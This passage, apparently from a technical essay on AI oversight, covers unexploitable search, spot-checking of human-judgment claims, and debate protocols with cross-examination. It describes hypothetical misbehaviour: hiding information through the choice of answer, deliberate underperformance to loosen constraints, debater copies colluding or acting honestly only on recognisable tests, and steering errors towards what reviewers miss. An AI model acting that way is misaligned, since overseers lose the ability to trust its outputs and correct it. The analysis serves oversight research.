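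They define the problem in two ways. In one, the AI has a secret second goal and picks the high-scoring answer that serves it best. In the other, it uses its choice of answer as a channel for hidden information. A solution has to prevent this while keeping the average score close to the best the AI can achieve. They expect that blocking the channel would also make secret goals hard to pursue, because the AI could no longer control which good answer it gives.

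Pfau and Irving explain why random constraints, the natural tool from complexity theory, fail here. A program of several hundred lines leaves the AI free to vary spacing, comments and names, so removing all its freedom could take thousands of constraints. No efficient algorithm is known for finding a program that satisfies them all. A few constraints are easy to get around. About one version in a million satisfies 20 constraints, but the AI can produce about a million versions of its chosen program by picking between two equally good phrasings in 20 places.

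Training methods that reward varied output have a similar weakness. In theory, the best policy would choose each answer in proportion to its score, leaving no room for a hidden message, but finding that policy is probably infeasible. A model that falls short of it can look more random by varying the names in its code while always including the same vulnerability.

Pfau and Irving propose a game between two AI players. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil", and Alice then gives an answer. Bob wins if his rule labels her answer evil and he can produce an answer with a similar score that the rule allows. Otherwise Alice wins. If Alice gives 1110 half the time in the ballast example, Bob can label only that string evil, offer 0101 instead and win half the games. If she picks each of the four strings equally often, no rule that labels a single string wins him more than a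 quarter of the games.

With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose among all the high-scoring answers with equal probability. If every harmful answer has a harmless neighbour with a similar score, at least half of her answers will be harmless. That guarantee is weak, and perfect training for variety would produce the same strategy. Pfau and Irving hope that the game will do better with limited computing power if Bob may use only rules that a short prompt can describe. Alice would then gain little by shuffling variable names, since few short prompts depend on them.

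A critic in the comments objected that a rule for spotting harmful code can be reversed to label harmless code evil. Bob could use the reversed rule against an Alice who always behaved well, and training would then push her to cause harm some of the time. A defender of the game replied that most rules would concern harmless features, and that Alice would find it hard to pursue the same secret aim across many questions. The defender conceded that preventing every harmful answer would require a much stronger assumption, which probably doesn't hold for hidden vulnerabilities in code.

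The critic preferred to train the AI to stay close to what a careful person would write next, because a person would often find harmful choices odd. But this requires a continuing supply of human work and could limit the AI to about human ability. Pfau and Irving suggested testing their own method by training a model to write vulnerable code, then training it on the game to see whether the vulnerabilities return to their usual rate.

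The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists unexploitable search among its open problems. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks how to restrict an answer's content, given that restricting its text only makes the model reword the answer. It also asks whether one could instead leave the model free to choose and prove that it picks arbitrarily among equally good answers.

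AISI's last question on this topic is how to stop a model from deliberately underperforming so that people constrain it too little. Suppose a user adds constraints until answer quality drops, and takes the drop as a sign that few good answers are left. A model that could satisfy ten more constraints might start giving worse answers early. The user would then stop, leaving the model with about a thousand times as many good answers to choose from as the user believed.

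## Claims that rest on human judgment

Most claims people would want an AI system to prove include steps that no formula captures. To check the claim "Every clause of this contract is fair", a program can split the contract into clauses, but someone has to judge each one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), a model drafts medical assessments, and confirming one requires a physician's judgment about the patient's records.

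Theorists model such a claim as a program that calls a black box, which stands for human judgment. The program asks the black box yes-or-no questions, such as "Is clause 17 fair?", and combines the answers into a conclusion. The verifier and the oracle both know the program and can query the black box. The model assumes that the same question always gets the same answer, which is not quite true of people. The user wants to confirm the conclusion with far fewer human judgments than the program would need.

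### Where the sum-check protocol fails

Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let *H*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if a person finds clause *xy* unfair and 0 if not. Every clause is fair exactly when the four values add up to 0. The sum-check protocol is designed to verify sums like this, but its last step requires the verifier to evaluate *H* at random numbers, say *H*(10, 3), and the contract has no clause (10, 3). A person could only make up an answer, and made-up answers would almost certainly not fit the single low-degree polynomial that the protocol requires.

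Only one multilinear polynomial has the right values at all four clauses. Its value at (10, 3) is

18*H*(0, 0) − 27*H*(0, 1) − 20*H*(1, 0) + 30*H*(1, 1).

The verifier can work this out only after getting all four judgments. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, it would generally need all 10,000, which is no better than having the whole contract read. A formula avoids this problem because its "and"s and "or"s turn into arithmetic that works for any numbers.

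A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party can query the same black box, whatever that black box is. The proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. That leaves open whether a protocol that avoids polynomials could establish the same result with a black box.

### What one oracle cannot prove

No interactive proof system with a single prover can check every PSPACE claim for every black box. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) considers a black box that answers each possible question by a coin toss. It proves that, with probability one, some problems in PSPACE relative to that box have no single-prover interactive proof.

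A verifier that can't ask every question can't reliably check the claim that a black box answers "yes" to an odd number of the questions of length *n*. A machine with polynomial memory can settle the claim by asking every question and keeping count. For *n* = 100 there are about 10^30 questions, so a verifier that asks a million of them will look at a typical question with probability at most about one in 10^24. If the count is odd, changing the black box's answer to that one question makes the count even and the claim false, but the verifier almost never detects the change. An oracle that could convince the verifier before the change can convince it afterwards by sending the same messages. The verifier is therefore wrong about at least one of the two black boxes.

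Nearly all black boxes pair up like this, so for any large enough *n* a given verifier gets at most two thirds of them right. The chance that it is right at all of infinitely many lengths is zero. Fortnow and Sipser had earlier proved the same for some problems in coNP with one specially built black box. Chang and colleagues proved it for nearly all black boxes and showed that the results extend to several provers who cannot communicate with each other.

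A 2025 result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan is closer to practice than an example that treats human judgments as coin tosses and asks for the parity of 10^30 of them. As Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) state it in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, no succinct protocol works for every computation that calls a black box, where "succinct" means that the verifier makes far fewer calls than the computation does. This holds even for interactive protocols, and even if soundness only has to hold against cheaters with limited computing power.

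Suppose 9,999 of the contract's clauses are fair and one is not. A lying oracle runs the program correctly, except that it pretends the person approved the unfair clause. The verifier can catch the lie only by asking about that clause, and the oracle has no reason to point it out.

The opposite claim, that some clause is unfair, is easy to prove because the oracle can name the clause and the verifier has to judge only that one. This is the asymmetry between NP and coNP again. The sum-check protocol removes it for ordinary formulas but can't do so for claims that rest on human judgment.

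### The relativisation heuristic

In 2025, AISI's alignment team drew from such results the general rule that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They reason that a person who checks an AI system's work is in effect a black box, because we can ask people questions but can't write them down as circuits or extend their judgments to arbitrary numbers. Chen and colleagues, in *How to Avoid Debate*, and Guan and colleagues both start from this rule.

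The AISI team offered the rule only as a heuristic, partly because they had no exact definition of a non-relativising result. They thought someone might find an application that breaks it, which could be good news, since methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule also covers only cases where something like a person does the checking, so it doesn't apply when, for example, a model proves to a hand-written program that it has computed a greatest common divisor correctly. And a result that relativises may still be useless in practice, because a black box that everyone can query represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machine's intuition.

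The rule is a sensible first test. If someone proposes to check legal advice with the sum-check protocol, one can ask who will supply the value at (10, 3). But Chang and colleagues' theorem concerns random black boxes, and Barbara and colleagues' rules out only a method that works for every computation, so a protocol could still exploit special structure in the task or the black box. The alternative is debate, in which a second oracle argues against the first. Debate works for all of PSPACE with any black box if one of the two oracles argues honestly.

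### Spot-checking a robust conclusion

Chen and colleagues kept to a single oracle and asked what structure would be enough. Their main answer is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its conclusion stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. One wrong answer can change many later questions, but the definition doesn't count those changes as further errors as long as the new questions are answered correctly.

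Their simplest protocol for robust computations has three steps:

1. The oracle runs the program, writes down every question it asked and every answer it got, and commits to this list with a hash tree.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the list leads to the claimed conclusion. That is, a program given these answers would ask exactly these questions and end with this result.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random. The oracle opens them, and a person answers the same questions. The verifier accepts only if all the answers match.

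The second step guarantees that a false conclusion must come from false answers, but it does not check whether the answers are genuine. Robustness guarantees that there are many false answers in that case, and the third step only has to find one of them.

Suppose the program uses 10,000 judgments, and its conclusion could change only if more than 2 per cent of them were wrong. An oracle that claims a false conclusion must falsify at least 201 entries. Each randomly chosen entry is correct with probability below 0.98, so the chance that 150 random checks find no false entry is below 0.98^150, or about 4.8 per cent. The verifier therefore catches the lie about 95 per cent of the time, using 150 judgments instead of 10,000. With 684 checks, the chance of missing it falls below one in a million. The same numbers of checks would suffice for ten million judgments, because only the fraction of false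 entries matters.

If the whole answer depends on one judgment, as in the contract with one unfair clause, 150 checks have only a 1.5 per cent chance of catching the lie. A 95 per cent chance would require 9,500 checks.

The protocol is only computationally sound, because it relies on a hash function. Chen and colleagues also give statistically sound versions, in which the verifier reads a few entries of the list and the oracle proves, through a longer exchange, that the list is close to one that supports the conclusion. If all the questions are known in advance, the oracle can use the layer-by-layer protocol for circuits to prove that it has quoted them correctly. If later questions depend on earlier answers, it must first send checksums of the list, so that it can't change the early answers afterwards.

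The table gives the resources the protocols need, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The computation has depth *D*, takes an input of length *n* and uses ℓ judgments, which fall into *d* levels if later questions depend on earlier answers. For the statistical protocols, the error is about 2^−σ.

| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's computing time | Judgments checked | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
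| Robust, questions known in advance | Statistical | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | σ/ε | *D* |
| Robust, questions depend on answers | Statistical | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | σ*d*/ε | *dD* |
| Robust, either kind | Computational | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree black box | Computational | *n* | 1 | Constant |

The statistical versions save human judgments but not necessarily computing time. With ε = 2 per cent, the term εℓ*D* reaches ℓ when the depth *D* is 50, so the verifier's computer does at least as much work as going through the whole list. This may be acceptable, since a lawyer's time costs far more than a computer's.

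### Which conclusions are robust

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Majority voting is less useful for claims like the one about the contract. Suppose 11 people judge each of the 10,000 clauses, and all 11 find one clause unfair. The oracle has to falsify six answers to change the majority on that clause, but those six are among 110,000. With 150 checks, the verifier catches the oracle about 0.8 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as with one judge per clause. Majority votes protect against random mistakes, but a lying oracle can concentrate its false answers on the clause that decides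 the claim. To make the conclusion robust, the user would have to weaken the claim, for example to "At least 95 per cent of the clauses are fair".

Even then, robustness depends on the particular contract. If 90 per cent of the clauses are fair, the oracle has to falsify 5 per cent of the judgments to pass the 95 per cent mark. If 94.9 per cent are fair, it has to falsify only 0.1 per cent, and 150 checks will usually miss those false judgments. The user can't tell which case applies without already knowing roughly how many clauses are fair. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question which realistic tasks are robust enough. Fractional block sensitivity, a finer measure from complexity theory, describes how easily a few hidden errors can flip a conclusion.

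An honest oracle can also fail, because it has to list the answers the person would give and, unless it asks the person all 10,000 questions, it has to predict them. If it predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, it passes 150 checks with probability 0.99^150, or about 22 per cent. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would need about 1,600 checks to distinguish an honest oracle with a 1 per cent error rate from a dishonest one with a 2 per cent error rate, if it is to reject the honest one and accept the dishonest one no more than about 5 per cent of the time each. The theorem avoids this problem because its black box is a fixed function that the oracle can query as often as it likes.

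The user also needs a program that breaks the question into judgments. Chen and colleagues note that their model doesn't cover tasks that people don't know how to do at all.

### Saved states and signed answers

Guan and colleagues replaced the hash tree with the saved states discussed earlier for two copies of a model. The oracle computes its list but doesn't send it. Each time the verifier wants an entry, it restores the oracle to its state just after finishing the list and asks for that entry alone, so the list is effectively fixed in advance. The protocol is statistically sound against any oracle that the verifier can fully reset. The verifier studies the program once, and after that its computing time doesn't depend on the program's size. To justify avoiding cryptography, Guan and colleagues cite recent AI results, still under review, that, if correct, refute the exponential time hypothesis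 and, in combination with that refutation, speed up an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

They also tested the protocol with a small image classifier as the human judge. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the claim was that most of a set of such partial views of an image show, for example, a 7. The sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million views. For every set, the verifier had to consult the classifier only about 76 times, with an error of 2^−40. The verifier saved time overall only above about seven million views, and for the largest claims the oracle took about 60 times as long as a direct computation.

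This small number of checks is enough only when the vote is lopsided. By the same arithmetic as for the contract, 76 checks give an error of 2^−40 only if the oracle would have to falsify about 30 per cent of the answers to change the outcome. If it had to falsify only 2 per cent, the verifier would need nearly 1,400 checks. The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but a classifier is an easier judge to work with than a person because it always gives the same answer to the same question.

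Goldwasser and Kalai replaced the conversation with a single short proof, which the oracle can update as it works. To check the proof, the verifier needs a secret key that hides which answers it will look at. They proved that something like this is necessary. If the public setup is short and anyone can check the proof by a fixed procedure that makes few calls to the black box, a cheating oracle can sometimes get a false claim accepted, even for a plain majority vote.

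Digital signatures can remove the need for robustness. Goldwasser and Kalai, and independently Chiesa and colleagues, studied a scheme in which whoever answers a question signs both the question and the answer. The oracle then proves that it has a validly signed answer for every question and that these answers lead to the conclusion. It can't pretend that the lawyer approved the unfair clause without forging her signature. The conclusion can therefore depend on a single judgment, and the verifier doesn't have to consult anyone.

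But the lawyer still has to make all 10,000 judgments once before the oracle can present them. Signatures therefore suit databases, laboratory tests, and judgments that many people will rely on later. They don't help a user who can't afford to have the contract read even once. The user also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key safe.

### Black boxes that are polynomials

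The last row of the table requires only one call to the black box and no robustness. It applies when the black box is a low-degree polynomial and answers on any numeric input, including (10, 3).

The oracle encodes its list as two polynomials, *G* for the questions and *F* for the answers, so that *G*(17) is the 17th question and *F*(17) its answer. It commits to both and proves that they lead to the conclusion. The verifier then picks a random number *u*, asks the oracle for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and calls the black box once to check that it answers *G*(*u*) with *F*(*u*). If any answer in the list is false, *F* differs from the correct polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a tiny fraction of points. With a million questions, a black box of degree 20 and about 2^128 numbers to pick from, the probability that the test misses a false answer is below one in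 10^31.

A database can serve as a black box of this kind, because some polynomial always agrees with its entries. Someone trustworthy then has to compute the polynomial's value at *u*, which in general depends on every entry. Human judges can't answer a query at *u*. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A user might train such a model to imitate human judgments and evaluate the model at *u*, but the proof would then be about the model's judgments rather than people's.

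### Errors that people share

All these protocols compare the oracle's list with what a person says, not with the truth. If a lawyer would wrongly approve a clause, an honest oracle lists it as approved and every check confirms it. The user learns that a person who answered all 10,000 questions would reach the same conclusion as the oracle.

A majority vote is good enough if human errors are rare and independent. If each of 11 lawyers independently misjudges a clause with probability 10 per cent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if the clause exploits a misunderstanding that 60 per cent of lawyers share, the majority of 11 is wrong about 75 per cent of the time, and asking more lawyers makes a wrong majority more likely.

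*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by AISI researchers, tries to state a sufficient assumption: people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. This fraction depends on where the questions come from. People may be wrong about 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but an AI system trained to win may steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1 per cent.

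A fixed program gives the oracle less room than a debate does to steer toward questions that people misjudge, because the program chooses the questions. The oracle regains that room if it also supplies the material being judged. Suppose lawyers misjudge 1% of the million ways to word a clause. An AI system drafting a contract of 10,000 clauses could in principle choose every clause from the 10,000 wordings that lawyers get wrong, even without intending to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that training for human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that AI errors may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know. They focus on research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which, they say, human judgment is systematically flawed. Recchia, Mangat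 and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that when evaluators check the work of more capable models, their biases can lead to systematic errors.

The AISI post proposes building the assumption into a debate. The opponent of a claim may pick a fraction ε of all questions and rewrite the human answers to them, and the claim stands only if it survives these changes. A commenter doubted that many claims would survive, because the answers that bear on any one claim are usually a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the opponent could rewrite every one of them. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows.

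A reply in the comments suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger expert teams who take more time, which gives a rough idea of ε if the kinds of questions that will come up are known. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. That would set ε by how much caution the user can accept, and people might still be wrong more often than ε allows.

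## Two opposed oracles before one judge

If an oracle falsely claims that all 10,000 clauses of a contract are fair, an opposing oracle can name an unfair one, and the verifier needs to read only that clause. If every clause is fair, the opposing oracle has no unfair clause to name.

In a *debate*, two provers argue opposite sides in front of a verifier, usually called the judge, who declares a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate in front of a person. The method depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is a theorem for some formal games, but with human judges only experiments can show whether it is true. From here on, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false.

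### Playing out a formula

Take the formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₂ or *x*₃) again, and the claim "There is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ that makes the formula true." Alice sets the variables that follow "there is" and Bob sets those that follow "for every", in the order they appear in the claim.

Alice makes *x*₁ true, which makes the first bracket true. If Bob makes *x*₂ true, Alice makes *x*₃ true. If he makes *x*₂ false, the second bracket is already true. The judge puts the three values into the formula, finds that it is true and declares Alice the winner.

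Now suppose Alice claims, "For every *x*₂ there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₃ the formula is true." Bob makes *x*₂ true, Alice chooses *x*₁, and Bob makes *x*₃ false. The second bracket is false whatever Alice chose, so Bob wins.

The side that is right can always win such a game, because a true "there is" guarantees Alice a good move and a false "for every" guarantees Bob one. Every problem in PSPACE translates into a quantified formula, so a debate with polynomially many turns can settle it. Like a single prover, debate can settle only problems in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins with best play. The idea goes back to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, who showed in 1981 that polynomial-time machines whose choices alternate between "there is" and "for every" solve exactly this class.

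For a Hex position, the debate consists of playing the game out from that position. If Alice claims that the player to move can force a win, she plays that side and Bob plays the other. The judge only has to know the rules and see who connects their two sides of the board.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate as a zero-sum game. One prover's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the other's is the probability that the judge rejects it. Training two copies of a model against each other should therefore favour the side that is right, as long as the training finds good enough strategies.

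### An opponent in place of random numbers

One prover answering random questions can also prove any claim in PSPACE, but the protocol must first turn the formula into a polynomial. A debate doesn't need this step because Bob, the opposing debater, already knows where the lie is. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of counting primes.

There are six primes from 0 to 15, but Alice claims there are seven. In each round she splits the current range in half and states a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her previous claim, and Bob picks a half to dispute.

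| Round | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3 and rules against Alice. If she had claimed six, she could have given a true count in every round, and Bob would have lost no matter which half he picked. There are about 10^30 numbers of up to 100 bits. A debate over all of them takes 100 rounds, and the judge tests only one number.

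In the protocol for the permanent, the verifier can't tell which of these smaller claims is false, so it has to merge them using random numbers. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to do this, because Bob points to the false one.

The same halving works for a program that runs for 2^100 steps with little memory. Alice states the contents of the memory halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step. The program has to be deterministic, because if its steps depend on chance, the starting state doesn't fix what the memory should contain halfway through.

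The judge in these debates only tests an actual number or step of the program. Similarly, a person judging the contract reads an actual clause and never has to supply a value for the non-existent clause (10, 3). Debate therefore still works when the claim depends on human judgment or any other black box. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, state this as a theorem for every black box, provided the judge may read the whole debate and each question to the black box fits in polynomial memory.

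The number of turns matters more in a debate than in a conversation with one prover. With one turn, Alice gives a certificate, so the debate settles problems in NP. With a fixed number of turns *n*, and Alice going first, it settles problems in the *n*th level of the polynomial hierarchy. Two turns, starting with Bob, can settle a claim such as "For every unfair clause, another clause corrects it." Bob names an unfair clause, Alice names the clause that corrects it, and the judge reads both. A ten-message conversation with one prover can be shortened to two messages, but a ten-turn debate can't in general be shortened to two turns unless the hierarchy collapses.

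### Cross-examination

A liar does much better if it can change its answer during the debate. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other trying to mislead the judge. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start, but only 74.4 per cent if any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. The test favoured the method, since both players could search thousands of continuations with full access to the judge.

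In ordinary language, a debater can change its story by using vague words. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four. She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the lower half, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the upper half, she lists 5 and 7. Bob could explain that she has counted 5 twice, but a similar explanation of a more complicated concept might be too long for the judge to follow.

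Barnes and Christiano proposed *cross-examination* in 2020 to prevent this. Before choosing which half to dispute, Bob asks a separate copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know what Bob will do with the answer. If it says "yes", Bob shows the judge that the ranges overlap. If it says "no", he disputes the upper half, which now contains only one prime. If other copies answer differently, he can show the judge the contradiction.

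Copies that answer independently can commit Alice to an exponentially large object. Suppose she claims that a formula with 2^100 clauses, described by a small circuit, is satisfiable. Anyone can ask a fresh copy of her for any variable's value. The copy sees only that variable's number, so the answers to all possible questions form a complete assignment, as they do with isolated provers.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment breaks at least one clause. Bob takes Alice's most likely answer for each variable and gives the number of a clause that those answers make false. The judge runs the circuit to find the clause's three variables. Because Alice's copies might answer at random, the judge asks 20 of them about each variable and rules against her unless all 20 agree every time and the clause comes out true. For this clause to pass, all 20 copies would have to give the less likely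 answer for at least one variable, which happens with probability below three in a million. If the formula is satisfiable, an honest Alice answers from a satisfying assignment and passes every time.

Debate with cross-examination can therefore settle every problem in NEXP, whereas two isolated provers that cooperate can in general confirm only the "yes" answers. The provers' verifier also needs a low-degree test and the sum-check protocol. In a cross-examination, Bob only has to name the broken clause, and if he wins, the judge concludes that the answer is "no". Because the judge looks only at actual clauses, the method also works with any black box.

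Bob needs to know how Alice's copies would answer so he can tell which clause their answers break. In theory, he has unlimited computing power and can question them as often as he likes. In practice, the two debaters might be versions of the same model, which would help Bob predict Alice's answers.

A *pointer* goes further by referring to a cell in a table so large that the judge couldn't write out the cell's address. Suppose each row of Alice's table records a program's memory after one more step, and the last row shows that the program ended with "yes". If the table is wrong, Bob gives the judge a pointer to a cell that doesn't follow from the row above. The judge moves the pointer to the few cells that determine its contents, reads them and checks the step. The table has no size limit, so the judge can settle any problem that a program can solve in finite time, however long. No real computer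 has unlimited memory, so the result is only of theoretical interest.

### Private questions to each side

In a *refereed game*, the judge exchanges private messages with two opposed provers, so it can hide from one what it has asked the other. According to Kol and Raz's *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014), Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that one round of such questions decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds decide exactly those in EXP. A judge with two opposed oracles can therefore determine the outcome, under perfect play, of any chess position on an *n* × *n* board. If the judge hides nothing, the game is an ordinary debate with coin tosses and can't decide problems outside PSPACE.

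Refereed games can't go beyond EXP because an exponential-time machine can work out the best strategies for both sides, even when the provers choose their moves at random. Unlike the copies of Alice in a cross-examination, a prover in a refereed game remembers its earlier answers and can adapt its later answers to them. This may explain why refereed games reach only EXP, not NEXP.

Feige and Kilian's protocol for EXP turns the computation into polynomials, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* explains, so it has the same problem with human judgment as the sum-check protocol. *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on refereed games, confirms that EXP is the upper limit with any black box but gives the equality with EXP only for problems without one.

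Kol and Raz used the same techniques to check ordinary computations that a user hands over to two rival cloud companies. The user gets the right answer with high probability as long as one of the two companies is reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol for a single prover would take at least 10,000 rounds for a circuit with 10,000 layers. With two opposed provers, the user can choose any number of rounds *r*, and the messages grow with the *r*th root of the number of layers, multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. For 10,000 layers, the root is 10,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with four.

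### Ranking alignment proposals by complexity class

Hubinger (2020), in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, ranked debate alongside other proposals for training AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can ask it questions. In recursive reward modelling, models help people evaluate other models. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another looks for information that would change the prediction.

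| Class | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R (everything a program can decide) | Amplification and market making with pointers |

Hubinger first showed only that amplification and recursive reward modelling reach PSPACE. He later placed them in a higher class after finding that a model can simulate an exponentially long computation by querying itself. For example, the answer to "What is in cell 40 after a trillion steps?" depends on the contents of a few nearby cells one step earlier, which depend on a few cells the step before that, and so on back to the start. There are exponentially many such questions, but each is short enough for a person to read and simple enough to answer from the model's answers about the previous step.

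The ranking assumes that the person can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm and consult the model during training. It also assumes that training finds a perfect model. The classes are lower bounds, so a proposal may handle a larger class than the table shows.

No real model will be perfect, since that would require solving problems that no physical computer can solve at scale. A safety argument that applies only to perfect models therefore gives little assurance about real ones. The EXP result is especially fragile. If the model gets an early step wrong, the error can carry through the whole chain of later answers, and there is no opponent to point it out. I would therefore not choose amplification over debate just because its class is larger.

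### How little the judge has to read

A debate can run to millions of lines, and a judge's time is limited. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate combined, that a judge has to read to reach the right verdict.

In their main protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer. Bob either accepts these values or gives the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and the values of its inputs, and checks only that gate.

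For example, four gates can compute the formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₂ or *x*₃):

- Gate 1 is "*x*₁ or *x*₂".
- Gate 2 is "not *x*₂".
- Gate 3 is "gate 2 or *x*₃".
- Gate 4 is "gate 1 and gate 3".

When only *x*₂ is true, the gates should have the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the formula is false. Alice claims it is true and writes 1, 0, 1, 1. Bob names gate 3. The judge sees that Alice gave it the value 1 although both its inputs are 0, and rules against her. Alice could make gate 3 consistent by changing gate 2 to 1, but then Bob would name gate 2, because *x*₂ is true. If the final output is wrong, at least one gate must have a value that doesn't follow from its inputs.

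For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most ⌈log₂(*s*)⌉ + 3 bits, because the gate's number takes up to ⌈log₂(*s*)⌉ bits and the three values take one bit each. This comes to 23 bits for a million gates, 33 for a billion and 43 for a trillion.

For a shallow circuit, the provers can instead trace a path from the output down to an input. If Alice says that an "or" gate is true, she points to one of its inputs that she says is true. If Bob says that an "and" gate is false, he points to one of its inputs that he says is false. The judge follows the path and checks the one bit of the question where it ends, reading in total at most one bit more than the number of layers.

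For harder problems, Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. The judge would normally have to read it all and run a polynomial-time program to decide who won. Instead, Alice writes out every gate of that program's circuit, and Bob names a faulty one. The judge then needs to read only O(log *n*) bits for any problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems with this property are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string for each input length.

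The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^*k* different positions across all possible runs. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most about three bits. Proving a slightly higher minimum for a problem in NP would be a breakthrough. A minimum of log₂(*n*) + 6 bits would imply that the problem's circuits need at least 8*n* gates, and the best bound proved so far is about 5*n*.

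For a million-bit input and a circuit with *n*³ gates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol requires reading 63 bits, which is still very little. They conclude that around 20 queries are enough for an input of that size, however complex the problem, but this is too low because it leaves out the constant factor.

The count leaves out the effort of human judgment, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem. If the disputed step is "A person finds clause 17 fair", the judge has to read clause 17, which may be thousands of bits long. Russell and Sundaram proved that such reading is unavoidable in general. With a random black box, no fixed polynomial limit on how much of the debate the judge reads is enough for all of PSPACE, or even all of NP, because some questions to the black box are longer than the limit. Without a black box, a judge who has read the question and tosses coins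 needs to read only a fixed number of bits of the debate. For the contract, debate still greatly reduces the judge's work.

### What the judge has to assume

An interactive proof with one prover protects the verifier however the prover cheats, but a debate protects the judge only if the side that is right plays well. For example, if Bob says nothing, Alice can claim any number of primes and win.

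Opposed provers, unlike cooperating ones, may communicate while the verifier questions them, except for the copies under cross-examination, but they must really be opposed. Two rival companies with reputations to protect may meet this condition, but two copies of one AI model might not, because both might care more about something outside the debate than about winning it. Bob could then choose not to challenge a lie that serves them both, and the transcript would look like an honest win for Alice. In Irving and colleagues' version, both systems may also give the same answer, so two colluding systems could agree on a false one and leave the judge no disagreement to decide.

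The user can test whether Bob exposes lies by asking questions with known answers. But if the models can recognise the test questions, they can oppose each other on those and collude on the rest, as the genies in Christiano's scheme might have done.

Even an honest Bob has to be extremely reliable. In each round of the debate about primes of up to 100 bits, Alice can confine her lie to one half of the range. If Bob picks the wrong half once, the remaining claim is true and Alice wins. If he has a 99 per cent chance of picking correctly in each round, he gets through all 100 rounds only about 37 per cent of the time.

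## Debaters who cannot find every flaw

The theorems about debate, like Hubinger's ranking of training proposals, assume perfect play, so they may have little bearing on real models. For example, perfect play at Hex on an *n* × *n* board is PSPACE-complete, so probably no physical machine can achieve it on a large board.

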